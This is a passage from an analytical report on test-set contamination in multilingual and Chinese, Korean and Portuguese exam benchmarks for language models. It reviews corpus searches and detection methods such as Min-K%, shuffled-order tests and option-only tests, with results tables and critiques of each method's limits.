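The 1,346 questions are C-Eval's validation set, whose answers Huang and colleagues published. They split each subject's questions at random, so the 12,342 test questions, whose answers are private, probably came from equally public sources. However, some matches may be copies of C-Eval itself. The search covered pages up to October 2023, after C-Eval's release, and some HellaSwag matches were on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. A copy of C-Eval's files would include the validation answers but not the test answers.

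Li and colleagues also compared pages from 2017–2020 with pages from 2020–2023. The share of questions found grew by up to 21 percentage points for the exam-based benchmarks, and by 0.2 to 0.3 points for WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA. Part of this growth may be artificial, because a search engine can't return old pages that have since disappeared, but exam questions clearly spread. MMLU came with a list of source pages for developers to avoid, which covered only 1.5% of the matches. Skipping every website on the list would have avoided 21% of them.

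### Did models score higher on the questions found?

Li and colleagues then tested five open models, each with about 6 or 7 billion parameters, on C-Eval. The table gives their accuracy in per cent and the gap between their scores on clean questions and on questions found with their answers.

| Model | Clean | All found | Found with the answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 31.35 | 33.44 | 33.64 | +2.29 |
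| Mistral 7B | 47.15 | 45.45 | 46.07 | −1.08 |
| Yi 6B | 67.18 | 80.03 | 81.17 | +13.99 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.19 | 61.69 | 62.89 | +6.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 55.08 | 56.49 | 58.87 | +3.79 |

The report's most striking result, an advantage of 14 points, comes from one model, Yi 6B. The average gap across the five models is about 5 points, though the average row printed in the report does not match these five. With subsets of this size, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 5 points either way, so only the Yi and Qwen gaps are clearly more than noise. Yi and Qwen come from Chinese developers, as does Baichuan2. Llama-2 and Mistral trained mainly on English and would have seen few Chinese exam pages.

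The effect on the whole score is smaller than the gap, because the clean questions count too. If a share $f$ of the questions is contaminated, and accuracy is $A_1$ on those and $A_0$ on the clean ones, then

$$\text{whole score} - A_0 = f\,(A_1 - A_0).$$

Yi's overall score is 5.9 points higher than its score on the clean subset, and Qwen's is 2.5 points higher. Yi's figure is its 12.85-point gap for all the questions found, multiplied by 45.8%. Using the 14-point gap would give 6.4 points, which is slightly too high because that gap holds only for questions found with their answers.

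Contamination in English had less consistent effects. Yi scored only 0.7 points higher on the MMLU questions found with their answers than on the clean ones, and several other models scored lower. OpenAI removed the flagged questions from GPT-4's exams, recomputed the scores and saw very little change overall, even though Li and colleagues counted more than 20% of the questions as contaminated in 9 of the 34 exams.

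### Were those questions just easier?

The 5.9-point difference measures score inflation only if the two subsets are equally hard, and they might not be. Teachers and students may post the standard questions on a topic more often than the obscure ones, and a model would do better on those without having memorised any.

OpenCompass' *Data Contamination Assessment*, the documentation of a Chinese platform for testing models, uses Li and colleagues' labels and breaks the results down by subject group. It gives only percentages, but readers can work out the question counts from them. For example, 85.61% and 67.63% are 119 and 94 out of 139. The table leaves out the 69 questions found without an answer.

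| Subject group | Clean questions | Found with the answer | Yi: clean → found | Qwen: clean → found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and maths | 270 | 139 | 53.70 → 85.61 | 47.41 → 67.63 |
| Humanities | 129 | 112 | 74.42 → 82.14 | 67.44 → 70.54 |
| Social science | 125 | 136 | 81.60 → 83.09 | 76.00 → 72.79 |
| Other | 195 | 160 | 72.31 → 75.00 | 58.46 → 61.88 |
| All | 719 | 547 | 67.32 → 81.17 | 58.97 → 67.82 |

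The clean subset is harder for these models because it has more science and maths, by far their weakest subject group. Science and maths makes up 38% of the clean questions but only 25% of those found with answers. If Yi had answered the questions in each subject group at its clean rate, it would still have scored 70.3% on the contaminated subset, 3 points above its clean score. The mix of subjects therefore explains about 3 of the 14 points, but not the other 11.

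Separating out C-Eval Hard, a set of eight difficult subjects such as advanced mathematics and college physics, reduces the gap further. It accounts for 124 of the 270 clean science and maths questions, but apparently for only about 20 of the 139 found with answers. Adjusting for this as well leaves a gap of about 9 points for Yi and 5 for Qwen. Yi's overall score would then be inflated by about 4 points rather than 5.9. Differences within subjects could shrink the gap again, for instance if the contaminated science questions come mostly from middle school.

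Yi scores almost 32 points higher on science and maths questions found online than on clean ones, but only 1.5 points higher in social science. This is partly because Yi already gets 82% of the clean social science questions right and has little room to improve. But if it had memorised the same share of answers in both groups, the two gaps would be much closer in size. Under the formula $p + c(1-p)$, where $p$ is the score on clean questions and $c$ is the share of answers memorised, the gaps imply that Yi memorised 69% of the answers in science and maths and 8% in social science. Yi's developers may have trained on a lot of science exams, or the science questions found online may be unusually easy.

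Results on the hard subjects are weak evidence that memory plays some part. Yi and Qwen score nearly the same on the clean hard questions, at 44% and 41%, but Yi gets 70% and Qwen 30% on the hard questions found online with answers. If these questions were just easier, Qwen should have done better on them too. With only about 20 questions, though, the difference could be luck.

Mistral did no better on the contaminated subset, but this may not mean that the contaminated questions are as hard as the rest, because models differ in which subjects they do well in. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored higher in science and maths than in the humanities, while Yi and Qwen did the opposite. A model that is weak in Chinese history or politics might not score higher on a subset with more of those questions.

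The gap can also understate how much contamination inflates scores. Questions that Bing didn't find may have reached a model through a purchased question bank or a PDF. A developer who trained on C-Eval's validation file would also have raised scores on both subsets. Comparing scores on exams written after the training data was collected avoids this problem, because no part of those exams can be in the data.

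### What happens when models train on test questions?

Researchers can also leak the questions on purpose. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) further trained four small open models on increasingly revealing material: first MMLU's official training questions, then the training sets of all the benchmarks in the study, then the exact wording of the test prompts, and finally the test questions.

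When its training data included the test questions, Llama-2 7B's score rose from 42.95% to 96.34% on MMLU and from 37.72% to 98.62% on the dialogue part of C3, a reading test built from exams for learners of Chinese. The gain depended on model size, as GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached only 52.25% on MMLU after the same training. Li and colleagues also thought larger models gained more from contaminated questions in ordinary training.

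These results are closer to an upper limit than an estimate of what happens in practice, because the researchers trained the models directly on the benchmark data. In pretraining, a question may occur a few times among trillions of tokens. Much of the rise on C3 also had nothing to do with leaked questions. Training Llama-2 7B on only MMLU's English training questions produced about two-thirds of the total gain, bringing its C3 score to 78.10%. This is probably because the model got used to answering multiple-choice questions. The same training cut its score on GSM8K, the school maths set, from 12.96% to 2.43%.

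A more realistic experiment is to pretrain one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the matches. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* did this in English and French, using 13-grams to find matches. This removed 0.14% to 0.19% of the documents, and the English models trained without them scored slightly lower. The drop may not all be score inflation, since the removed pages may have taught the model something useful.

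Effects can be much larger when leaked items enter during fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 Greek logic puzzles shared a 13-gram with the training data. The researchers had not checked that source because they assumed nobody had trained on it. When they removed the 175 puzzles, scores changed by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model. A leak can therefore distort comparisons between models even when they all trained on data from the same pool.

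### What did searches in Korean and Portuguese find?

Hong and colleagues used n-grams to search for KMMLU's questions in the Korean part of FineWeb2, a large multilingual web corpus. They flagged 1.88% of the 35,030 questions, or roughly 660. Memorising the answers to all 660 would raise a model's score of 60% by less than one percentage point. KMMLU's creators had used a different check, based on the probabilities that models assign to the questions.

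Hong and colleagues found a larger overlap within KMMLU itself, with 5.46% contamination between its training and test sets. A developer who trains on KMMLU's training set may therefore leak more test questions to the model than one who trains on FineWeb2. If the model remembered all the leaked questions, a score of 60% would rise by about 2 points.

Scores can also be too high even when models haven't trained on the questions. Models scored markedly higher on KMMLU questions that give away the answer than on questions without faults. Other faults, such as having no proper answer, lowered scores.

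Hong and colleagues then built two new benchmarks. For KMMLU-Redux, they removed faulty, duplicate, contaminated and easy questions from KMMLU's technical licence exams, leaving 2,587. Models scored lower on it, as expected without the easy questions, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.995), so any inflation in KMMLU scores doesn't seem to favour some models much over others. KMMLU-Pro has 2,822 questions from the latest exams for 14 professions, such as lawyer and pharmacist. A search of FineWeb2 and KMMLU's other sets found none of them.

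Ko, Son and Choi (2025), in *Understand, Solve and Translate*, also found no matches for KSM, a set of 1,428 Korean maths problems from olympiads, teacher tests and the college entrance exam, but their search was much narrower. They looked for exact text in only 149 of the 58 million Korean documents in FineWeb2, chosen because they matched the sources of the problems. The search would have missed a copy on a student's blog or one with formulas in a different notation. The notation problem is a serious limitation because GPT-4o had transcribed the maths problems from screenshots. The set also includes 210 entrance exam and mock exam questions that over 70% of candidates got wrong, and it would be surprising if nobody had discussed those online. The result is therefore very weak evidence that models had not seen the problems.

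The latest Korean contamination check is in *GLAN-QnA-KR* (2026), which describes a training set that a model wrote from a list of subjects. Its developers compared three-character sequences in a sample of 20,000 items with those in seven Korean benchmarks, including KMMLU, and judged the set essentially free of contamination. They note that no standard method exists for Korean. Their result applies to one synthetic dataset, not to web text.

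Brazilian exams are easier to find in web text. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports a search of three web corpora for questions from a collection of Portuguese tests. A match required three 50-character strings from the same question. Only ENEM, from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and BLUEX, from university entrance exams, had considerable contamination. All three corpora contained some contaminated questions. Leaving out the affected tests barely changed the comparison between models trained on different corpora. This result does not show whether contamination inflated the ENEM scores, because the researchers dropped the whole test instead of comparing its clean and contaminated questions.

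### Why is C-Eval's figure so much higher than KMMLU's?

Li and colleagues found 45.8% of C-Eval's public questions, 24 times the share that Hong and colleagues found for KMMLU. The two teams searched different things in different ways, so these figures don't show that Chinese exams leak 24 times as much as Korean ones.

Li and colleagues counted any page whose address was in Common Crawl, whereas FineWeb2 contains only text that survived filtering and the removal of duplicates, and filters can discard short exam pages. Even for the same benchmark and method, the results depend heavily on the corpus. Xu and colleagues found 27.7% of a sample of MMLU questions in DCLM but 13.5% and 9.0% in two crawls from early 2025. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that most of 44,000 English benchmark questions had no significant overlap with a sample of another corpus, FineWeb-Edu.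 In Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, the rate for GSM8K went from 0.7% in one crawl to 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after, presumably because the middle crawl included a copy of the whole test set.

The matching rules differ too. METEOR accepts partial matches, while an n-gram match breaks wherever a Korean word ending changes. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that also accepts words with similar meanings, and lists 36 benchmark questions that this search flagged but exact search did not. People checked them by hand and found that several were real leaks with different wording.

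AGIEval includes official gaokao papers, which C-Eval's creators avoided because they were too easy to find online. If exact search detected Chinese exam questions as well as Li and colleagues' method does, AGIEval's rate should be at least as high as C-Eval's. Xu and colleagues found 3.1% of AGIEval in DCLM, and the rates in the monitored 2025 crawls range from 2.7% to 9.4%. For MMLU, the exact search in DCLM and the Bing search gave similar rates, 27.7% and 29.1%. So exact search may work much worse for Chinese questions than for English ones. But AGIEval's rates could also be lower because DCLM is an English corpus, a single crawl covers only part of the web, and AGIEval also has English questions.

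Li and colleagues tested their method against Meta's own figures for Llama 2 and got similar results, 8.3% against 8.4% for HellaSwag and 8.7% against 11% for MMLU. Both benchmarks are in English, so this doesn't show how many of the 616 Chinese matches are false alarms. Differences in method probably explain a good part of the gap between C-Eval and KMMLU, but nobody can say how much without applying the same search to both. Running Hong and colleagues' search for C-Eval in the Chinese part of FineWeb2 would be a fairly easy way to find out.

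### Does taking questions from PDFs prevent leaks?

Many benchmark builders hope to avoid contamination by taking questions from PDFs and textbooks. Romanou and colleagues took much of INCLUDE's new material from these sources, which they considered less likely to be in web training data. Ko and colleagues attribute their lack of matches to having downloaded the exams by hand as PDFs or as HWP files, a Korean word processor format.

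C-Eval is the strongest evidence that taking questions from PDF and Word files doesn't keep them out of public web text. Most of its questions came from such files, yet it had the highest match rate of the six benchmarks that Li and colleagues searched. Taking a question from a PDF doesn't remove copies of it from web pages. Some of the matches may be copies of C-Eval itself, but even then, using PDFs gave no lasting protection.

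The best evidence that questions from PDFs appear less often in web text comes from Korea, where the same team used the same kind of search on both types of source. It found matches for 1.88% of KMMLU, which came from a website, and none for KMMLU-Pro, which came from official PDFs. At KMMLU's rate, KMMLU-Pro would have had about 53 matches, so the difference is not due to chance. But KMMLU-Pro contains only exams from the most recent year, while FineWeb2 contains web pages from 2013 to 2024. Websites had little time to copy the questions before the corpus ended, which could explain the result even if the use of PDFs made no difference.

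PDFs can also make leaks harder to find. *IndicParam* (2025), a benchmark of Indian exam questions from official PDFs, used different text-recognition tools for different scripts, partly to preserve the joined consonants of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Experts then corrected the text by hand. If a website extracted the same exam paper with a less accurate tool, its copy will have different errors, and an exact search may miss it even though a model could still learn the answers from it. A low match rate is therefore weaker evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated when its questions come from PDFs than when they were copied from web pages.

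## What can be detected without access to the training data?

Besides searching a public corpus for benchmark questions, researchers can look for traces of the questions in the model itself. A model trained on an exam question should assign an unusually high probability to the question's exact wording, and it may pick the right answer even when the tester hides the question.

### Perplexity and Min-K%

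Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. For a text $x$ made up of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 3 means the model gave the actual next token a probability of one in three, on geometric average. Training on a text lowers its perplexity, but plain wording does too, so an unseen question in everyday words may well have a lower perplexity than one from the training data that is full of chemical names.

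Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least probable tokens. New text usually has a few words that a model would not expect, such as a name or a number, and training on the text makes those words more probable. Their method, Min-K%, takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms:

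$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x_i \in M}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $M$ is the set of those tokens. They found that a k of 20 worked best. Scores closer to zero suggest that the model has seen the text.

A question of ten tokens, eight with a probability of 0.5 and two with a probability of 0.01, has a perplexity of 4.4 and a Min-20% score of −4.6. If training raises the probability of the two rare tokens to 0.1, the perplexity falls to 2.8 and the Min-20% score rises to −2.3. The other eight tokens don't affect the Min-20% score.

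To test the method, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a set of 394 Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 and 394 about events from 2023 onwards. The tested models could have trained only on the older articles. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72, meaning it scored a seen text higher than an unseen one 72% of the time. Perplexity reached 0.67, and guessing would give 0.5. Detection worked better on longer texts, with an AUC of 0.88 for 512-word excerpts from books, which are much longer than exam questions.

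Even 0.72 may be too high. WikiMIA, which *Gap-K%* (2026) still uses to test a newer method, labels texts as seen or unseen by date. A model may have trained on other pages about the people in an old article, which would make the article easier to predict even if the model had never trained on it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports lower scores for Min-K% on five open models, averaging 56 to 62 for original texts and 53 to 58 for paraphrases. If these are AUC percentages, as is usual, Min-K% is only a little better than guessing.

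*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% also tends to flag unseen text as training data when it is made up of common words. Min-K%++, a refined version, corrects for this, but it needs the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which closed models don't provide.

These methods therefore provide very little evidence about a single exam question. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces the noise, but differences between the two sets of text other than contamination also affect the averages.

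### Two Taiwanese benchmarks compared

Chen and colleagues used Min-K% to compare their benchmark, TMLU, with the earlier TMMLU-plus, most of whose questions they had found on a single exam website. They sampled 2,000 questions and gave each one, with its options, to six base models (models not fine-tuned for chat). For all six models, the scores suggested more exposure to TMMLU-plus than to TMLU.

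Chen and colleagues took this as support for collecting questions from PDF and Word files. TMLU's questions are longer on average, and length affects the score, so they had removed its longest questions to try to make the comparison fair. But TMMLU-plus also covers more subjects, and some of its questions are in the simplified characters of mainland China, which most Chinese training text uses.

A physics question about the energy levels of hydrogen appears in both TMLU and TMMLU-plus. TMLU has the formula in LaTeX, while TMMLU-plus has it as a garbled string in which the exponent looks like an ordinary digit. The two versions will get different Min-K% scores, whatever the model trained on. The overlap is another sign that taking questions from PDFs doesn't keep them off the web.

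The agreement between the six models is weak evidence of a leak, because TMMLU-plus should score as more familiar on all of them if its wording is simply easier to predict. A good control would be a model that was certainly never trained on the website. If TMMLU-plus also scored as more familiar on that model, the wording would be the likelier explanation. The result is consistent with a leak from the website, but the presence of the website's text in the mC4 corpus is better evidence of one.

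### Are paraphrases a fair comparison?

Comparing each question with its paraphrase keeps the subject and difficulty the same. Son and colleagues did this for KMMLU, their Korean benchmark, by having GPT-4 Turbo rewrite 2,000 test questions twice. They then used perplexity to measure how well eight open models predicted the originals and the rewrites. A model that had memorised the originals should predict them better than the rewrites.

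| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot-Ko 12.8B | 9.96 | 9.00 | 10% |
| Yi 34B | 3.01 | 2.53 | 16% |
| Yi 34B Chat | 3.35 | 2.78 | 17% |
| Yi-Ko 34B | 12.81 | 9.54 | 26% |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.07 | 2.59 | 16% |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 5.43 | 3.85 | 29% |
| Qwen 72B | 10.75 | 7.23 | 33% |
| Qwen 72B Chat | 15.63 | 9.88 | 37% |

(Perplexities are not comparable between models, because models split Korean into tokens differently.)

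The paraphrases had lower perplexity than the original questions with every model. Son and colleagues concluded that the models were not familiar with the originals, but added that this doesn't rule out contamination.

However, paraphrases written by a language model are probably easier to predict than exam questions anyway. A language model writes by choosing probable tokens, and the settings Son and colleagues used make it favour the most probable ones even more. Exam questions are terse and technical.

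The table supports this explanation. The reduction appears in Polyglot-Ko, which was trained only on Korean, and in Llama-2, for which Korean made up just 0.06% of the training data. It is also larger in each chat model than in its base version, by a wide margin for Llama-2. Fine-tuning for chat doesn't change a model's pretraining data, but it does make the model better at predicting chatbot-style prose. None of this proves the explanation, which could be tested directly by paraphrasing exam questions published after a model's training ended and checking whether the perplexity still falls.

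If paraphrases do have this advantage, the check could miss a large leak. Suppose Yi 34B had not been trained on KMMLU and had the perplexities in the table. If it were then trained on a fifth of the originals, and the perplexity of that fifth fell to 1.5, the average for all the originals would be $0.8 \times 3.01 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 2.71$. This is still above the paraphrases' 2.53, so the model would pass the check despite having memorised a fifth of the test.

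Training on a question may also make its paraphrase more familiar. On WikiMIA, Shi and colleagues detected ChatGPT's paraphrases of seen articles almost as well as the originals, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.76 for one model, for example. This would shrink the difference that Son and colleagues were looking for. (A later method, STAMP, avoids part of the problem by comparing machine-written versions only with each other.)

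### Can the model finish the question?

Son and colleagues could not access the probabilities from GPT-4 or HyperCLOVA X, a Korean commercial model, so they tested whether the models could continue the questions. They joined each question to its answer, cut the text at five random points, and checked whether the model reproduced the next three or five words. Researchers have used similar fill-in tests on C-Eval.

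Exact continuations were rare. The average accuracy for three words was 0.4% for GPT-4 and 1.4% for HyperCLOVA X. But HyperCLOVA X scored above 40% on 69 questions, compared with 21 for GPT-4. In GPT-4's highest-scoring examples, the missing words mostly repeated something earlier in the prompt. HyperCLOVA X sometimes produced wording that was not in the prompt. For example, given the start of a statement about car parks with lifting machinery, it reproduced almost word for word the requirement for at least a metre of clear space beside the turntable.

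Son and colleagues suspected that HyperCLOVA X had trained on websites with fragments of the exams. It may instead have learned the sentence from the parking regulations, which the exam question seems to follow closely. Many Korean licensing exams cover regulations, so this kind of false alarm could be common. Checking whether a model can recite a question can also miss leaks, because the model may have memorized that the answer is B without memorizing the question's wording.

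### Shuffling the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model gives to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it gives to the same questions in random orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that trained on the benchmark file might give that order a higher probability, but there is no reason to expect this from a model that never trained on it.

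They divide the benchmark into blocks of consecutive questions. For block $i$, they compute

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled order}),$$

and then use a standard statistical test (a t-test) to check whether the average $s_i$ is above zero. This gives a p-value, the probability of so large a difference if the model never trained on the benchmark. Few other detection methods come with a known rate of false alarms.

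To find out how many times a benchmark must appear in the training data for the test to detect it, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. Further experiments put the threshold at about four copies.

The test is suited to detecting leaks of a benchmark's own files, but exam questions mostly leak in other ways. The published order of the questions exists only in the benchmark's files. A preparation site may put each question on its own page or follow the order of the exam paper, while the benchmark combines questions from hundreds of papers. Huang and colleagues, for instance, divided C-Eval's questions at random. A model could have memorized every question and answer from such sites and still assign no extra probability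 to the published order. Oren and colleagues say that the test covers only verbatim copies of a test set, and they mention the professional exams behind MMLU as a source it would miss.

If the builders keep the original exam order instead, the test may raise false alarms. Exam papers often group questions by topic or attach several to one passage, and related questions are easier for a model to predict when they are together. For 14 of MMLU's 57 files, even models that could not have trained on MMLU, such as the older GPT-2, gave the published order a suspiciously high probability. Oren and colleagues left those files out and got p-values of 0.014 for Llama-2 7B and 0.011 for Mistral 7B on the other 43, which they describe as a sign of mild contamination.

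### Nearly every multilingual benchmark flagged

*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) applied this test to seven open models and seven multilingual benchmarks, and marked 45 of the 49 model-benchmark pairs as contaminated.

None of the seven benchmarks comes from exams. XNLI and PAWS-X test how the meanings of two sentences relate, XQuAD tests reading, XCOPA and XStoryCloze test everyday reasoning, XL-Sum tests news summarisation, and FLORES tests translation. The result is therefore not direct evidence about C-Eval or KMMLU.

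The results from Ahuja and colleagues may also include false alarms. XQuAD has several questions on each paragraph, FLORES has consecutive sentences from the same articles, and XNLI has groups of three items that share a sentence. If they kept the items in file order, any competent model could predict that order more easily than a shuffled one. They mention no control model like the ones that exposed the problem in MMLU.

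However, their earlier, smaller tests had not flagged XNLI or XStoryCloze in older versions of three of the models. If grouping alone caused the flags, it should have affected those versions too, unless the smaller tests were too weak to detect the effect. Some of the 45 findings are probably real, but identifying them would require a rerun with control models.

### Shuffling the options

Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, applied the same idea within each question. They measured the probability of the question with its four options in each of the 24 possible orders, and counted it as leaked if the published order was the most probable. For an unseen question whose options have no natural order, the chance of this is 1 in 24, or 4.2%.

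This test can detect leaks from exam websites, because a copied question usually keeps its options in the original order. It only requires that the benchmark's builders kept that order too.

Ni and colleagues tested the method by training models on 500 benchmark questions and then mixing these with 500 others. The table shows how many of the trained questions and how many of the others the method flagged. The second number is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

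| Times trained on each question | CMMLU, Qwen2 7B: caught | CMMLU: others flagged | MMLU, Llama-2 7B: caught | MMLU: others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 6% | 62% | 20% |
| 2 | 54% | 5% | 76% | 18% |
| 3 | 82% | 5% | 93% | 18% |
| 5 | 98% | 5% | 95% | 18% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 97% | 15% |

On CMMLU, the method flagged about as many of the other questions as chance predicts. On MMLU, it flagged up to five times as many. Llama-2 may already have trained on some of MMLU, or the options may have a natural order. For example, numbers and dates usually run from low to high, and "all of the above" comes last. The method can't distinguish between these explanations.

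Ni and colleagues then tested 35 open models. On CMMLU, nearly all of them ranked the published order of the answer options first for about 4% of the questions, the rate expected by chance. They suggest that CMMLU's creators may have shuffled the options, or that developers may have done so in the training data. If the creators did, exam websites have the options in a different order, and the low figure does not show whether questions leaked from those sites.

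A second version, meant for such cases, flags a question if any one order of the answer options has an unusually high probability. It is much less reliable. With the threshold that gave the best overall accuracy, it did no better than chance on CMMLU questions that Qwen2 had trained on once, and it flagged 16% to 22% of questions that were not in the added training. Qwen models ranked highest for leaks on CMMLU by this measure, but options with a natural order would also trigger it.

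The strongest result is for CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark. Each question has five options, which can be arranged in 120 orders, so the published order would rank first by chance 0.8% of the time. For Qwen2 72B, it ranked first on 42% of the questions. Ni and colleagues describe the Qwen family's figures as almost ten times those of other models. A natural order to the options is unlikely to explain such a large difference, because it should affect all models that read Chinese well. Qwen2 very probably trained on many of these questions with the options in this order, but the test can't show whether they came from CMB's files or from exam websites. It also can't show whether the training data included the answers, because the test uses the questions and options without the key.

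### Answering without the question

In an option-only test, the model gets the options but not the question. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 17 open models and six benchmarks in *Does Question Really Matter?*. Qwen2 72B chose the right answer for 53.2% of C-Eval's public questions and 43.9% of CMMLU's, compared with 25% for guessing.

They considered three explanations. A model might favour a particular position, such as option A, but shuffling the options made almost no difference. It might favour answers that are common or plausible in themselves. To test this, they kept each correct answer and replaced the three wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. Qwen2 72B's accuracy then fell to 32.5% on C-Eval and 30.7% on CMMLU. Since the model needed the original set of options to do well, they concluded that it had mostly memorised the sets during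 training.

They also don't rule out that a model can reason from the options, which often reveal what the question must be. In C-Eval's question about the Lorenz curve, for example, two of the four options contradict themselves, so a model that eliminates them has a 50% chance of answering correctly without seeing or remembering the question. Replacing the wrong options removes these clues, just as it would disrupt a memory of the set.

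Two of their other findings support different explanations. All the models scored close to chance in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are bare numbers or "true" and "false". This favours reasoning, because such options offer few clues, although sets of numbers may also be harder to memorise. But MiniCPM3, a Chinese model with 4 billion parameters, scored higher than Llama-3 70B on CMMLU without the questions, even though it scored much lower with them. If the models were only reasoning from clues, the stronger model should have scored higher in both cases. MiniCPM3 either memorised more of the questions or learned more about how Chinese examiners write wrong answers.

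Cao and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained Llama-3 8B on the questions from 15 of 30 randomly chosen CMMLU subjects, then tested it on all 30, showing it only the answer options. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 62.9% in the trained subjects and only from 32.0% to 34.4% in the others. So training on questions can produce high option-only scores, and the model learned more than a general strategy for guessing. The experiment doesn't show that Qwen2 got its score this way. In a similar experiment with Llama-2 7B on MMLU, accuracy in the untrained subjects rose by almost 9 points, so general guessing strategies can also contribute.

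### How accurate is the option-only detector?

Cao and colleagues turned the test into a detector called OPD. It shuffles a question's options four times, prompts the model for the answer each time without showing the question, and flags the question if the model answers correctly at least $T$ times. To test OPD, they trained Llama-2 7B on 5,000 HellaSwag questions, then mixed these with 5,000 MMLU questions that served as the clean set.

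| Right answers needed | Contaminated questions caught | Flagged questions that were contaminated | Clean questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 84.7% | 76.4% | 26% |
| 3 of 4 | 76.6% | 83.0% | 16% |
| 4 of 4 | 58.3% | 92.1% | 5% |

The last column follows from the other two. Two right answers out of four is a low bar. A model that guesses at random each time would reach it with probability

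$$1 - 0.75^4 - 4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^3 \approx 0.26,$$

which is the rate at which OPD flagged clean questions.

The detector looks better in this experiment than it would in most real cases, because half the questions were contaminated. If only 2% were, which is close to what Hong and colleagues found for KMMLU in FineWeb2, about 6% of the questions flagged by the two-answer rule would be contaminated, and about 19% of those flagged by the four-answer rule.

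The choice of benchmarks also makes the task easier. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible ending to a text, and a program wrote the wrong endings. Training on 5,000 of these questions could teach a model to recognise the program's style, which would help it even on HellaSwag questions it had not seen. A fairer test would use unseen HellaSwag questions as the clean set. The experiment included no Chinese exam questions.

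Cao and colleagues used OPD to remove questions that the 17 models could answer from the options alone. So few C-Eval questions remained that they left C-Eval out of the results. Qwen2 72B scored 82.6% on the reduced CMMLU, about 5 points lower than on the full version. But removing questions that models find easy will lower scores even if nothing has leaked, so the 5-point drop is not an estimate of score inflation.

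### Six assessments of Chinese chat models

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the CONDA workshop on data contamination, combines several of these methods. It applies them to six chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, using M3KE, a benchmark of 20,477 Chinese exam questions. Three of the models are successive versions of ChatGLM, and only the first came out before M3KE.

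Liu and colleagues started by giving the ChatGLM models part of a question and asking for the rest, usually the options. Newer versions reproduced more of the missing text. They may have memorised more, but newer models also follow instructions better, and Liu and colleagues note that the models sometimes answered the question instead of supplying options.

Next they fine-tuned the first ChatGLM on 20% to 100% of M3KE. Even after training on the full dataset, the model generally scored below later versions of ChatGLM. They took this as a hint that the later versions had trained on similar material, though those versions may just be better models.

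The other four assessments changed the questions. The table gives percentage accuracy for the social science subjects, where the effects were among the largest.

| Model | Original | No question | Options shuffled | Question rewritten | Rewritten and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM1 6B | 36.5 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 33.1 | 31.5 |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 53.2 | 28.9 | 53.4 | 41.4 | 38.6 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 57.2 | 28.4 | 55.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
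| InternLM 7B | 58.6 | 29.4 | 54.6 | 43.9 | 42.1 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 59.9 | 27.8 | 54.1 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 61.2 | 30.5 | 56.9 | 42.4 | 40.9 |

When the models saw only the answer options, their accuracy was close to chance, between 23.5% and 31.1% in every subject and school level. By contrast, Cao and colleagues report 53.2% for Qwen2 72B on C-Eval. The models here were much smaller, and they were chat models, which Cao and colleagues excluded because fine-tuning may teach a model to reject input that has no question. A low option-only score from a chat model is therefore poor evidence that it never saw the questions.

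Shuffling the options lowered most models' scores by about 5 points or less, so they were not just remembering the answer letters. Rewriting the questions with GPT-4 lowered the scores of every model except ChatGLM1 by 12 to 26 points. This larger drop is odd, because GPT-4's rewrites of KMMLU were easier to predict. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had trained on such questions without mastering the material.

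GPT-4 may also have damaged some of the questions, for example by dropping a condition that the answer depends on, and the paper describes no check for this. If damage were the only cause of the losses, and models could only guess at damaged questions, ChatGLM2's loss of 12 points would mean that GPT-4 had damaged about 40% of the questions, while Baichuan2's loss would mean it had damaged about 75%. Both models were given the same questions, so damage alone can't explain the results. Baichuan2 depended more on the original wording, either because it had memorised more of it or because it performs worse on unfamiliar phrasing.

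### What each method can find

The table lists the methods by the access they need. All of them work in the language of the test, and none reliably detects a question that the model learned in translation.

| Method | Access needed | Leaks it can reveal | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
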